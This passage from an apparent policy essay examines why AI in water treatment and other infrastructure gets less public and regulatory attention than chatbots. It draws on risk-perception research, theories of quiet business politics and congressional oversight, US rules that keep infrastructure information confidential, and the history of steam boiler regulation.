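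Comparing chatbots and dosing models one characteristic at a time does not neatly show chatbots scoring high on dread and unfamiliarity and dosing models scoring low. The entries below are judgements, not survey responses.

| Characteristic | Chatbot that encourages self-harm | Model that underdoses disinfectant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary exposure | Mostly, though less so for a child | No, unless residents stop drinking tap water |
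| Control by the person exposed | Can close the conversation | None |
| Catastrophic potential | Usually one person at a time | A whole town at once |
| Visibility | Text on a screen | Invisible |
| Delay before harm | Hours to months | Often days |
| Newness | New product | New model in an old service |

The dosing error looks at least as frightening in nearly every row. Voluntariness alone might matter a great deal. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, as Zinn and Taylor-Gooby recount in *Risk as an Interdisciplinary Research Area*. Critics objected that Starr had inferred people's preferences without asking them, and the figure shouldn't carry much weight. Still, Slovic's two factors seem to predict that people would fear a faulty dosing model more than a faulty chatbot.

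The most likely explanation is that people can only dread a hazard they have in mind. Someone asked about tap water thinks of a familiar service and gives it a low score. The same person might give a very high score to "a computer program that learns by itself and decides how much disinfectant goes into your water", even though both descriptions can refer to the same plant. If this is right, infrastructure AI draws a weak response because few people have heard of it, and the response could change quickly once more people do.

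Opinion about a technology can change. *Beyond Communication and Risk in a Post-Pandemic World*, a study based on a Spanish survey on radon, notes that people at first associated nuclear energy with growth and prosperity, but that its image deteriorated as environmental and health risks emerged.

An accident can cause such a change by signaling worse to come. Kasperson and colleagues contrast a train wreck with a small accident at a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory. The wreck may kill many people yet cause little disturbance beyond their families and friends, because people think they understand trains. The small accident may cause great public concern if people take it to mean that nobody fully understands or controls the technology. A harmful chatbot conversation easily becomes such a signal because readers can wonder what the developer's next, more capable model will do, whereas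 a low chlorine reading mostly suggests that a pump or sensor needs repair.

Public concern about a utility's AI would rise if an investigator blamed a model for a failure. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, argues that events have a high potential for secondary effects when people dread them, understand them poorly or both. He adds that distrust of institutions plays an important part. The utility's own statements could add to the concern. The 1988 paper lists, among events with potentially high signal value, a regulator's assurance that a contaminant in the water supply poses only a very low risk compared with other risks. People may conclude that the managers don't care about those who will suffer harm. So the theory predicts very little public concern about infrastructure AI for years, then a great deal after one well-publicised failure, even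 a fairly small one.

### Hidden hazards and working infrastructure

Roger and Jeanne Kasperson developed the idea of attenuation further in *Hidden Hazards* (1991) to examine why some hazards grow unnoticed until they can cause a disaster. They identify five kinds. Global elusive hazards, such as acid rain, have causes and effects spread over large areas and long periods. Ideological hazards stay hidden because widely held beliefs lead people to play down the harm or exaggerate the benefits. Marginal hazards fall on people at the edges of a society or economy, out of sight of those at its centre. Amplified hazards have social effects that conventional risk assessments leave out. Value-threatening hazards change institutions and ways of life faster than a society can respond.

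A dosing error could be a marginal hazard if it happened in a small, poor town with one part-time operator and no local newspaper. It could be an ideological hazard if managers were so convinced that automation improves reliability that they stopped looking for cases where it doesn't. It fits the global elusive kind poorly, since the harm would usually stay within one water system. Harm from a chatbot can be hidden too. If heavy use slowly changed how teenagers form friendships, that would be a value-threatening hazard, and no single conversation would reveal it. The Kaspersons' account therefore suggests that reporters will overlook slow and diffuse harm from both chatbots and infrastructure.

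Hazards can also stay hidden within an organisation. *From emergence to recoverability*, a theoretical paper about software in health care, describes two ways this happens. Staff often can't see a system's internal state, so they treat intermittent errors and extra manual work as local nuisances. They also invent workarounds, which keep patients safe but make it less likely that anyone will report the underlying fault. The same can happen at a treatment plant. Suppose an operator learns that the model underdoses after heavy rain and adds a little chlorine by hand on wet days. The operator is doing a good job, but is also preventing the low readings that might have led the vendor or the regulator to find the problem.

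The sociologist Susan Leigh Star explained why outsiders seldom look for such things. In *The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (1999), she called her article "a call to study boring things", such as plugs, standards and bureaucratic forms. *Notes on Susan Leigh Star's The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (2020) lists the nine properties she attributed to infrastructure. It sits inside other structures and supports tasks invisibly, its users learn to take it for granted, and it inherits the strengths and limits of whatever was there before. It also becomes visible when it breaks, so few people think about a bridge or the power grid until a flood washes the bridge away or the lights go out.

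For Star, whether something counts as infrastructure depends on who is using it. A family making tea doesn't notice the dosing controller, but the engineer who maintains it works with it every day. This helps explain why trade journals cover machine learning in water treatment while national newspapers hardly do. It also suggests that chatbots could become less visible. A language model inside a navigation app or a hospital booking system is already close to being infrastructure in Star's sense, and the Brookings survey suggests that most people already overlook the AI in such everyday products.

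On Star's account, the public will notice a dosing model only after a breakdown, as happened with boilers and power grids. But good engineering is meant to prevent breakdowns. If a fixed limit blocks a dangerous dose and the plant switches to manual control, the taps keep running and residents notice nothing, even though the model has failed badly. A model that wastes chemicals every day never causes a breakdown. And if the water stops, residents notice the shortage, not the model.

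Other scholars think the claim about breakdown is too simple. The anthropologist Brian Larkin argued in *The Politics and Poetics of Infrastructure* (2013) that invisibility is only one end of a range, and that governments also build infrastructure as a spectacle for citizens. A utility that advertises its "AI-powered" network similarly draws attention to it, which gives reporters a reason to ask about the model before anything goes wrong.

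### The study of 128 hazard events

Much of this theory rests on individual cases, which researchers can choose to suit the argument. Renn, Burns and colleagues (1992), in a paper also called *The Social Amplification of Risk*, took a more systematic approach, collecting data on 128 hazard events in the United States. They recorded the volume of press coverage and the physical consequences of each event, including how many people it exposed and how many it injured or killed. Students rated how they perceived the risks, and panels of experts estimated the wider social and economic effects. The researchers could then see which of these measures were correlated.

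Exposure predicted the public response better than casualties did. In these data, the two had a correlation of only .19, which means they shared less than 4% of their variation. The researchers could therefore infer very little about how many people an event had hurt from how many it had exposed. Suppose a contaminated water supply reaches 200,000 people and makes none of them seriously ill, while a factory fire kills a dozen workers and threatens nobody else. The study suggests that the water supply could well provoke the stronger public response.

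The other main result was that the volume of press coverage was roughly proportional to the physical impact of the event.

The public response didn't follow the number of dead and injured, which gives some support to the view that attention to risk is distorted. *Social amplification of risk*, an earlier report by the same researchers on the 128 events, also concluded that social processes substantially shape an event's social and economic impact. A regulator who looked only at deaths would therefore misjudge the likely public reaction.

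The same results also count against the claim. If coverage roughly follows physical impact, the simplest explanation for the thin coverage of infrastructure AI is that it has done little physical harm so far. Responding to exposure is not obviously irrational either, because the death toll of a single accident depends partly on luck, and an event that exposes a whole city but hurts nobody may be a good warning about next time. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a review that covers the psychology of risk, treats the number of people exposed as a third dimension of perceived risk, alongside dread and familiarity. A public that cares about exposure ought to care a great deal about water and electricity, where one fault can affect a whole town.

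So the 128 events suggest that people would respond strongly to an AI failure in infrastructure if it exposed many of them, they heard about it, and someone identified the AI. The study covered only reported events, so it provides little evidence about harm that stays inside a plant. It also counts harm by event, whereas radon and smoking, two standard examples of attenuation, kill people one at a time over decades without producing anything a newspaper would call an event. The finding about the press is therefore compatible with serious neglect of slow harm.

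The measurements have weaknesses too. Students aren't typical of the public. Members of the expert panels could read newspapers, so their estimates of an event's effects may partly reflect how much coverage it got. The events are also decades old. Kasperson and colleagues noted in a 2022 review that the framework predates social media, and they cited research by Hopfer and colleagues showing that social media can amplify a risk for one audience while attenuating it for another. The balance that Renn and colleagues found in the American press may not hold today for a screenshot of a chatbot.

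### What surveys ask about AI

The obvious test would be to have people rate AI uses, including infrastructure, for dread, unfamiliarity and exposure. Recent surveys come close to this. For *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organisations, asked 3,513 UK residents about the benefits and dangers of eight uses, including driverless cars, facial recognition in policing, the assessment of cancer risk, large language models and mental health chatbots. Driverless cars were among the uses that worried people most. None of the eight was in water treatment, the power grid or food supply, so respondents could not report worries about AI in those areas.

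*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Pew Research Center, 2025) reported that about three-quarters of American adults accepted at least a small role for AI in forecasting the weather, while about the same share wanted it to play no role in advising people about their faith. Forecasting the weather is fairly similar to forecasting electricity demand, so the result hints that most people may be relaxed about AI doing this kind of background analysis. But the survey asked whether AI should have a role, not how dangerous it is, and a weather forecast doesn't control physical equipment, as AI in infrastructure can.

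Few respondents to a better survey would already have an opinion about AI in chlorine dosing, so the interviewer would have to describe it first, and the description is itself a risk signal. A high score would show how people react after hearing about the AI, but little about why they were unconcerned before. Researchers could reduce this problem by describing the same plant to two random groups and mentioning the model to only one. If that group was much more worried, the result would support the idea that the familiarity of the service conceals the novelty of the control system.

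### Weak predictions and a missing baseline

The social amplification framework has a reputation for explaining events only after they happen. Zinn and Taylor-Gooby write that it "has proved to have weak predictive ability", and that research like Slovic's did not fulfil earlier hopes of predicting which risks people would accept. In 1988 the framework's creators left open whether a full theory could predict the response to a new risk, and in a 2022 review Kasperson and colleagues call social amplification a conceptual framework, not a theory. Defenders reply that a framework can help organise evidence without predicting anything.

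That is a fair defence of the framework as a research tool, but it limits what anyone can conclude about AI. If the public had ignored chatbots and panicked about water treatment, the same ideas would have explained that just as well. Chatbots would have been a voluntary and familiar product, much like a search engine, and the dosing model would have been an invisible, involuntary threat to a whole town. An explanation that fits either outcome gets little support from the one that occurred. The prediction that a modest failure will cause an outsized reaction once someone blames AI is more useful, because it could be wrong. If a confirmed AI dosing failure received no more coverage than an ordinary pump failure that did the same damage, that would be evidence against the idea of signal value.

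The framework also omits much that might matter. According to the 2022 review, the researchers who applied it to opioids found that it gave too little weight to economic incentives. Vendors and utilities have economic incentives too, and a theory about perception is poorly suited to explaining how they respond to them.

A more basic objection is that calling a response "attenuated" requires knowing how strong it should have been. Yet the 1988 paper denies that there is a "true" risk that society then distorts, since it counts social responses as part of the risk. Critics, including Steve Rayner, complained that the framework nevertheless treats the experts' assessment as correct and everything after it as distortion. They have a point, because the same paper describes radon as a "well-documented and significant" hazard and measures the public's reaction against that description.

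Jerry Busby and colleagues have proposed dropping the idea of a correct answer and studying how groups come to hold views of a risk that others dispute, including how each group explains the other's reaction. For AI in infrastructure, this would mean asking why a water engineer may regard a dosing model as just another controller while an AI safety researcher regards it as an untested system in charge of a public necessity. Such a study could be valuable, and might well show that each knows something the other doesn't, but it wouldn't tell a legislator which of them to believe.

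Most people who speak of neglected risks want a baseline against which to compare the attention a risk gets. Radon has one, because epidemiologists can estimate how many lung cancers it causes. There is no comparable estimate for AI that controls infrastructure. The theory of risk perception can explain how the public would overlook a serious danger in a treatment plant, but the public would overlook a perfectly safe dosing model in the same way.

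## The explanation from politics: low public interest leaves rules to operators

Someone decides what a water plant must prove before it uses a dosing model, even if the public never thinks about such models. Political scientists have studied how such decisions turn out when voters aren't paying attention. Some found that managers of large firms tend to get the rules they prefer. Others explained why legislators rarely look for problems until someone complains. Both findings seem to fit infrastructure AI, but they come from research on company takeovers and the US Congress, so applying them to a waterworks requires some care.

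### Takeover rules and quiet politics

A hostile takeover is the purchase of a company against its managers' wishes. It can cost managers and workers their jobs, but few voters follow the rules on when buyers may attempt one. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper traced how those rules developed in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. The rules became more permissive in some countries and more restrictive in others. According to *Quiet politics*, a review of the book, Culpepper concluded that neither governing parties nor coalitions of interest groups could account for the differences. In all four countries, managers of large firms got the rules they favoured, often against substantial political opposition.

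Culpepper's explanation rests on salience, which is how much the voting public notices and cares about an issue. When salience is low, politicians gain few votes by learning a technical subject, so they defer to the managers who already know it. Reporters defer to them too. Managers also sit on the working groups that draft the rules. Culpepper attributes managers' influence to these advantages, not to campaign donations.

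One of Culpepper's cases is the Peters Committee, which wrote a voluntary code of corporate governance for the Netherlands in 1997. A former chief executive chaired it. Share-issuing companies, pension funds and the Amsterdam Stock Exchange had representatives on it, but the unions had none. Dutch companies essentially ignored its 40 recommendations, and scholars of corporate finance treat it as a textbook failure of self-regulation. Culpepper thinks the committee served managers well, because they mainly wanted to keep their defences against takeovers.

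Managers lose much of this advantage once voters care. In the last chapter of his book, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper writes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up." After the airline Swissair collapsed in 2001, the Swiss public learned how much its failed managers had earned. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, recount how campaigners then forced a referendum on executive pay. Business opposed the proposal, but 67.9% of voters accepted it in 2013.

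Four countries and one area of law are a narrow base for such a broad claim, but other evidence also supports it. Mark Smith studied more than 2,000 issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, took a position. According to American Affairs, he found that the Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. In *Why citizen groups outpace business in EU agenda-setting*, Stevens finds that citizen groups that appear in the media have more influence than business over the European Union's agenda. Without coverage, the two sides are more evenly matched, which is a weaker result than Culpepper's.

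### What this predicts for utility and freight software

Suppose a government agency considers requiring an independent test of any model that sets chlorine doses. Utilities, software vendors and consulting engineers know what such a test would cost and which plants could pass it. Most residents don't know the proposal exists. On Culpepper's account, the agency will ask a working group of operators and vendors for advice, and the final rule will look much like what they wanted. A change of governing party should make little difference. A poisoning that investigators traced to a model could change the politics within weeks.

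The theory allows for strict rules. Dutch managers wanted strong legal protection from takeovers, and a utility manager might want a strict official standard for dosing models, because meeting it would be a good defence in court. Vendors might prefer a looser standard that lets them update products without a new test. Culpepper expects quiet committees to settle such disputes between businesses. The result could be quite safe, since a utility has good reasons to avoid harming its customers. But nobody on the committee would be responsible for asking whether residents would accept the remaining risk.

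Freight and warehouse software should attract little public interest for a similar reason, with two exceptions. A supermarket chain that buys chilled transport is an expert customer, able to demand temperature records and refuse to pay for spoiled goods even when the public isn't interested. Warehouse workers may also belong to a union, which can complain to the press about the pace set by routing software. Household water customers rarely have either kind of organisation acting for them.

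Some of this already seems to be true. The security agencies' 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology is voluntary, which fits the theory. But limits on legal authority could also explain this. According to notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security § 673* (2024), when Congress expanded the sharing of cybersecurity information in 2015, it specified that the law gave the Department of Homeland Security no new authority to set cybersecurity standards for private operators. An agency without the power to issue binding rules will issue voluntary ones regardless of what managers want. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to study dosing models as Culpepper studied takeovers, by finding out what operators asked for, who opposed them and who won. No such study of infrastructure AI appears in this literature.

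### Waiting for complaints

Legislators could make up for low public interest in a subject by inspecting it themselves. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gives a well-known account of why they often don't. It distinguishes two ways Congress can check on the agencies that carry out its laws. In "police-patrol" oversight, members go looking for misbehaviour, as officers on patrol do. In "fire-alarm" oversight, they wait for affected people to complain.

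Politicians have clear reasons to wait for complaints. McCubbins, in *Abdication or Delegation?*, points out that waiting takes little time, that a complaint shows the trouble matters to constituents, and that members can claim credit for fixing it. A member who spends a month inspecting an agency may find a problem that no voter cares about. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) calls such inspections "mundane" work and notes that responding to complaints attracts headlines.

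A chatbot user is well placed to raise an alarm, and nobody involved needs to understand how a language model works. If a teenager has a harmful conversation with a chatbot, the parents can show it to a legislator as easily as to a reporter. The legislator can then hold a hearing, question the company's executives and ask the relevant agency why it did nothing.

Water customers can also complain, but about the water rather than the model. People who think the water made them sick can tell their representative, who can press the drinking-water regulator to investigate. The alarm has then worked even though no customer knew about the model. Whether other plants with the same model get a warning depends on how thoroughly the investigators trace the cause.

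Complaints therefore catch large, noticeable infrastructure failures reasonably well but often miss small or slow ones. They are especially poor at catching a fault before it hurts anyone, because nobody has anything to complain about yet. Complaints also miss some chatbot harms, since a user may be quite satisfied with a conversation in which a chatbot persuaded them of something false.

Interest groups can raise alarms on behalf of people who haven't noticed a problem, but some know more than others at the outset. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, discusses a model where an organised group already has the expertise to understand an agency's proposal, while an unorganised one has to spend money to find out what it means. Here, utilities and vendors are the organised group and residents are the unorganised one. Bawn also warns that those who raise alarms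 have a stake in the outcome, so their reports aren't necessarily credible. American agencies must generally publish proposed rules and invite comments, so residents have a formal chance to object. McCubbins observes, however, that legislators risk little if such people stay silent, because groups that don't take part are unlikely to become an electoral force.

Despite the metaphor's popularity, it is unclear how much Congress relies on alarms. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (Selin 2023) uses new data to show that Congress oversees agencies much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. Yet Brookings' *A Congressional Oversight Office* argues that Congress has largely abandoned routine, forward-looking checks. Both could be right, since a committee can send many letters to agencies without looking for problems that nobody has reported. The theory is also about legislators,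 not sector regulators. A regulator may inspect plants routinely and find a low chlorine level without waiting for a complaint.

### Access to chatbots and to plants

Independent researchers can partly replace both legislators and complaining customers if they have access to the system. Even when the system is a public chatbot that anyone can test, their access is incomplete. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) complain in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that developers don't share the usage logs and internal incident reports that would show how often a failure happens in ordinary use.

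A researcher who wants to study a dosing model often needs the vendor's consent as well as the plant's, because a licence can restrict who may examine the software or publish test results. The plant's security rules also limit who may connect equipment to its controllers. Even a cooperative manager may refuse, because the plant could need months to fix a published weakness in equipment that has to keep running.

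These refusals are partly justified. Suppose a tester finds that a dosing controller accepts false readings from a chlorine sensor without checking them against a second sensor. If the report names the plant and the controller, an attacker who reads it can learn which reading to fake. A report on a chatbot can also help people misuse it, but the developer can usually change the model or its filters centrally. A plant's best option is probably to let vetted outsiders test a replica and to publish the lesson without the location. That protects the plant, but the public has to trust the testers.

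### What US law keeps confidential

American law also keeps some information about infrastructure security secret. A commission that President Clinton set up in 1996 found that infrastructure owners and the government needed to share information about threats and weaknesses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security*, owners were reluctant to hand over confidential business information. Congress responded with the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002. Under the act, if owners volunteer security information to the government, the government must keep it from the public and limit how anyone can use it.

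The protection covers only information that concerns the security of critical infrastructure and is not customarily in the public domain. The owner must submit the information voluntarily and state in writing that it expects protection. CISA's *PCII Program Fact Sheet* (2022) adds that a submission can't replace a report that regulations require. A utility that must report its chlorine readings therefore can't hide them by sending them to CISA.

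For information that qualifies, the law has these effects:

| Who wants the information, or for what | Effect of the law |
| --- | --- |
| Member of the public, under the federal Freedom of Information Act | Blocked |
| Member of the public, asking a state or city that received it through the programme | Blocked |
| Party to a civil lawsuit | No direct use without the submitter's written consent, if the submission was in good faith |
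| Agency, for an unrelated regulatory purpose | Needs consent from the submitter and the programme's manager |
| Criminal investigators and prosecutors | Allowed |
| Congress and its auditors at the Government Accountability Office | Allowed |
| Anyone who lawfully obtains the same facts another way | Allowed |

A federal employee who knowingly discloses protected information without authority faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The government can still warn the public about a threat, but it must protect the identity of whoever supplied the information.

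How much of this applies to AI depends on what went wrong. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2006) defines protected information mainly as information about attacks, misuse and similar conduct, and about a system's ability to resist them. An assessment of whether an attacker could fool a dosing model seems to fit that definition easily, but a record of a model that drifted with no attacker involved fits less clearly. The regulations cover past operational problems only so far as they relate to that kind of interference or incapacitation.

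The regulations interpret the shield broadly in lawsuits, extending it to drafts and copies that the submitter keeps, including the opinions and conclusions in them. Suppose a utility sends CISA a study concluding that its dosing model is easy to deceive, and an attacker then deceives it. Injured residents could still use evidence they lawfully obtained elsewhere, such as medical records, but probably not the utility's copy of the study, which might be the best evidence that managers knew of the danger.

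Public interest groups objected to the law from the start. The Congressional Research Service (2003) reports that they argued existing exemptions from disclosure already gave enough protection and the new one was too broad. Supporters could answer, with some truth, that without the new exemption many owners would never have submitted anything to the government, so the public has lost little. Congress can still inspect the submissions, but residents and reporters lose material they could use to raise an alarm, and legislators tend to wait for an alarm before they act.

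The law is probably a minor cause of the public's ignorance about infrastructure AI, though. It covers only what owners choose to submit, and outsiders would find it hard to get a private utility's internal logs even if Congress repealed the law. Ownership, contracts and the public's lack of any reason to ask probably matter more.

### Who does AI safety research

If outsiders can't easily study plants, they will probably publish on other things. Strauss and colleagues examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by staff of five large developers and six American universities. They classed 1,178 as safety and reliability research, 795 from the universities and 383 from the companies. The companies had more influence than their share of the papers would indicate, since other researchers cited the safety work of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind more than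 that of any of the six universities. Developers employ the researchers who wrote the corporate papers, so they largely decide what those researchers study. Foundations also pay for research. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and two other philanthropic funders supported the study by Strauss and colleagues.

The researchers then searched titles and abstracts for eight areas where they considered the risks of deployed AI high. Some were sectors, such as medicine and finance, and others were problems, such as misinformation and copyright. Together they accounted for 6% of the universities' generative AI papers and 4% of the companies'. After dividing credit for papers with authors elsewhere, the study found about 62 papers on medicine and 45 on finance out of roughly 5,100. Only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers counted as safety research, or roughly 16 and 8 papers.

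Water, power, food and freight weren't among the study's eight areas, so it has no count of papers on them. It also left out most of the people likely to write about a chlorine controller, such as water engineers at other universities, and most of the forecasting and control models that plants use, because these models aren't generative AI. The figures do show that the best-known AI safety researchers wrote little about particular places of use, even hospitals and banks, which are far more visible than pumping stations.

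Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. A more charitable explanation is that work on a general model can help many users at once, as when a developer stops a model from inventing facts and every hospital, bank and waterworks that uses it benefits. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, a 2026 essay by a security practitioner at a software company, uses the term "factory-gate fallacy" for the belief that safety work ends where a model is made. It argues that utilities, among other organisations, need their own safety staff because a model's risks depend on what it connects to. It concedes that some research, such as work on a model's internal workings, has to happen near the developers.

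The essay also cites a survey of more than 670 professionals in 45 countries, which found that about 77% of organisations were working on AI governance. About half of the professionals doing this work were in legal, privacy, ethics or compliance departments. They may be good at checking a contract, but few could tell whether a dosing model is safe after heavy rain. A legislator who wants a second opinion on that may have to ask the vendor or the utility, which is the deference to expertise that Culpepper describes.

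### When companies ask for rules

Frontier developers don't behave as a simple version of this theory predicts. A business that prefers quiet politics has no obvious reason to say on television that its product could be dangerous. But in May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, did so before a US Senate subcommittee and asked for a new agency to license the most capable models.

Altman may have meant it. Or chatbots may already have been so prominent that his company could no longer avoid attention and, since it couldn't avoid rules, wanted to help write them. A company can also ask for oversight in general while fighting particular laws. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules. The AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* found 249 cases that fit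 patterns of industry capture in 100 articles about AI policy, most often claims such as "regulation stifles innovation" and attempts to get around existing law. Neither figure shows that the lobbying worked. SOMO's total covers much more than AI, and the articles all came from around four major policy events, when lobbying was probably intense.

Businesses sometimes make an issue more prominent on purpose. Morgan and Ibsen describe how German banks fought EU rules on how much capital they must hold, a subject few voters normally follow. The banks argued that the rules would reduce lending to small firms, won over other businesses and unions, and got the rules loosened. British companies tried something similar when they warned that leaving the EU would damage the economy, but opponents dismissed the warnings as "Project Fear" and the companies lost. Morgan and Ibsen conclude that salience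 is "socially constructed", although they accept that technical issues are less likely to become prominent.

If they are right, public interest in infrastructure AI could grow. A vendor could raise it by warning that a safety rule would increase water bills, or a consumer group could publish a list of towns where software sets the chlorine dose. Frontier developers may also have drawn attention to their own models by talking about the dangers, in which case public attention would partly result from what companies do as well as limit it.

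In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, Culpepper (2021) replied to a collection of articles that included Morgan and Ibsen's. He agreed that salience varies with the political context, but argued that some issues, such as immigration, executive pay and income tax, are typically prominent because voters in most places care about them. By the same reasoning, water bills are probably a prominent issue almost anywhere, but the software that controls chemical dosing of the water is not.

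Culpepper also accepted that populist politicians had made it harder for managers to win by pointing to their expertise, that businesses were learning to fight in public, and that single companies were replacing trade associations as the main lobbyists. The last two changes fit frontier developers fairly well. But he maintained that quiet politics was "alive and well", citing research on Ireland and Hungary, where governments kept up their deals with multinational companies through years of noisy public argument about other issues. A government could likewise debate chatbots regularly while leaving the rules for water software to a committee.

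Culpepper worried most about the media, which he regards as the way voters learn what governments are doing and governments learn what voters care about. Reporters cover what they think people want to hear about, which isn't always what matters most, and the media fill this role less well when audiences no longer see the same news. A reporter also has to know that a dosing model exists before deciding whether readers would care about it.

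## What earlier technologies show about which uses are regulated first

People may react to hazards they can picture, and legislators to complaints. Both explanations predict that rules will reach a technology's visible uses before its unseen ones, even if the unseen ones do more damage. AI in infrastructure is too new to test this prediction, but steam boilers, packaged food, power-grid software and the year-2000 date fault are old enough.

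### Boilers on passenger steamboats

On early American steamboats, boilers tended to explode at the dock. The pump that fed them water ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat did. The crew kept the fire burning to save time, so the water level fell and the fire weakened the exposed metal.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate of 3,270 deaths from boiler explosions across the US between 1816 and 1848, or about 100 a year. Congress reacted to particular explosions. The Aetna killed 13 people in New York harbour in 1824, and a bill followed but soon failed. The Helen McGregor killed about 60 near Memphis in 1830. The government then paid for experiments on boilers, often called the first federal research grant, but a bill of 1832 failed. The Senate passed another bill in early 1838. That April, the Moselle exploded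 near Cincinnati, killing 151, and the House finally acted.

The U.S. steamboat act of 7 July 1838 (*An Act to provide for the better security of the lives...*) required a boiler inspection every six months. A crew member whose negligence killed someone was guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years' hard labour. In a lawsuit over a burst boiler, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence until the owner showed otherwise. But the act gave inspectors no standard to inspect against, and their only income was a $5 fee from the boat's owner, so they had little incentive to be strict. Langlois and colleagues found that the law had no measurable effect on explosions.

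The second law came in August 1852. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, puts the death toll from seven boiler explosions in the preceding eight months at more than 700. That looks too high for explosions alone, since the data in Langlois and colleagues imply about 240 such deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852. This time the U.S. Congress set a real test, which required an inspector to fill each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure. The working pressure of high-pressure boilers could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. The government now paid the inspectors.

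These stricter rules applied to steamers "carrying passengers". In section 42, the U.S. Congress exempted tugs, towing boats and ferries. Boats without passengers stayed under the weak 1838 system for many years, although a tug's boiler could kill its crew just as easily. This division between passenger boats and working boats is almost exactly what we would expect from both explanations. Ferries are an exception because they carried passengers too, unless people were so used to them that they no longer thought of them as dangerous.

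The 1852 law seems to have reduced explosions. Langlois and colleagues fitted a regression to the explosion rate per person-mile from 1825 to 1860, allowing for a trend over time, the average age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. Their coefficient for the years after the law implies about 65% fewer explosions than the earlier trend would have produced. But the explosion rate was already falling steeply, and deaths per million person-miles fell from 0.60 in 1825 to 0.08 in 1851 as boatbuilders improved their iron and installed pumps that ran while the boat was docked. Some of those improvements spread just before 1852, and the regression has only eight years of data after the law, so the 65% estimate could easily include part of their effect.

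Explosions may also have been the wrong priority by then. Scientific American listed 474 steamboat deaths in 1860, of which explosions caused 125 and collisions 308. But 300 of the collision deaths came from one accident, the loss of the Lady Elgin on Lake Michigan, so explosions would probably have caused more deaths than collisions in a different year. The 1852 act was also broader than its reputation suggests, since it required lifeboats, fire pumps and licensed pilots.

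### Boilers in factories and mills

In November 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* complained that the country inspected marine boilers even though "there are hundreds of boilers on land to one on water". Most states had some law on the subject, but it described these laws as so inefficient that they amounted to almost nothing.

The toll on land was larger. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reports that 170 boilers exploded in the US in 1880, killing 259 people. Of those explosions, 47 were at sawmills and other woodworking mills, and 15 were on vessels. *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history by Cook, a safety engineer at California's boiler agency, puts the deaths in the early 1900s at 400 to 500 a year. So factory and mill boilers were killing several times as many people each year as steamboats had when Congress acted, and no state had yet adopted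 a full boiler code.

Those totals don't account for the number of boilers or for population growth, though. If there really were 200 boilers on land for each one on water, the 1880 figures imply that a marine boiler was about 19 times as likely to explode, even after decades of federal inspection. Relative to population, the steamboat toll before 1848 and the general toll in 1880 and the 1900s were all roughly five to seven deaths per million people a year. It was therefore reasonable for Congress to start with boats, but the limited response to a hazard of about the same size over the next half-century is harder to defend.

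One likely reason Congress regulated steamboat boilers before land boilers is that explosions on land killed fewer people at a time. The average land explosion in 1880 killed between one and two people, usually workers. On the western rivers in 1837 the average was about 11, and the victims could include a legislator's constituents from several states. The Constitution may also explain the order, because Congress could regulate navigation between states, while factories were a matter for each state. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* reports that Alabama and several other states passed steamboat laws from 1826 onwards, but that these had little effect because they covered only travel within a state. The regulation of locomotives fits the constitutional explanation too. Fitch, in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, an insurance paper from about 1916,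 notes that federal rules had recently reached locomotive boilers, although most of the locomotives that had exploded were pulling freight.

A disaster on land did not guarantee a law either. In February 1850, a boiler explosion at a hat factory on Hague Street in Manhattan killed more than 60 people, many of them boys. *George Herman Babcock*, a profile by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, says regulators adopted rules based on the society's code only after another 65 years and thousands more explosions.

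The explosion that did change the law was no deadlier. On 20 March 1905, an old reserve boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and set fire to the building, killing 58 people and injuring well over 100 more. The National Board, an association of boiler inspectors, says the factory's chief engineer distrusted the boiler and used it only reluctantly. J. F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) adds that a manager at the leading boiler insurer thought the defect had been "impossible to discover". Manufacturers objected to "needless government interference", but Massachusetts passed its boiler act in 1907, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a 114-page national code in 1915.

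By 1905, insurers' inspectors and mechanical engineers knew what a good boiler rule would contain, knowledge that had been lacking at the time of Hague Street. Insurers had been inspecting boilers since 1866, and by 1915 they were finding about 179,000 defects a year, of which they called about 22,000 dangerous. Inspectors and engineers knew, for example, that cracks could form out of sight in a lap seam, where one iron plate overlaps another. Cook lists the safety factors that states then imposed, meaning the ratio of a boiler's bursting pressure to its permitted pressure. Massachusetts matched these to the risk, requiring 5 for a new boiler, 6 for a lap-seam boiler over 20 years old and 8 for a second-hand one.

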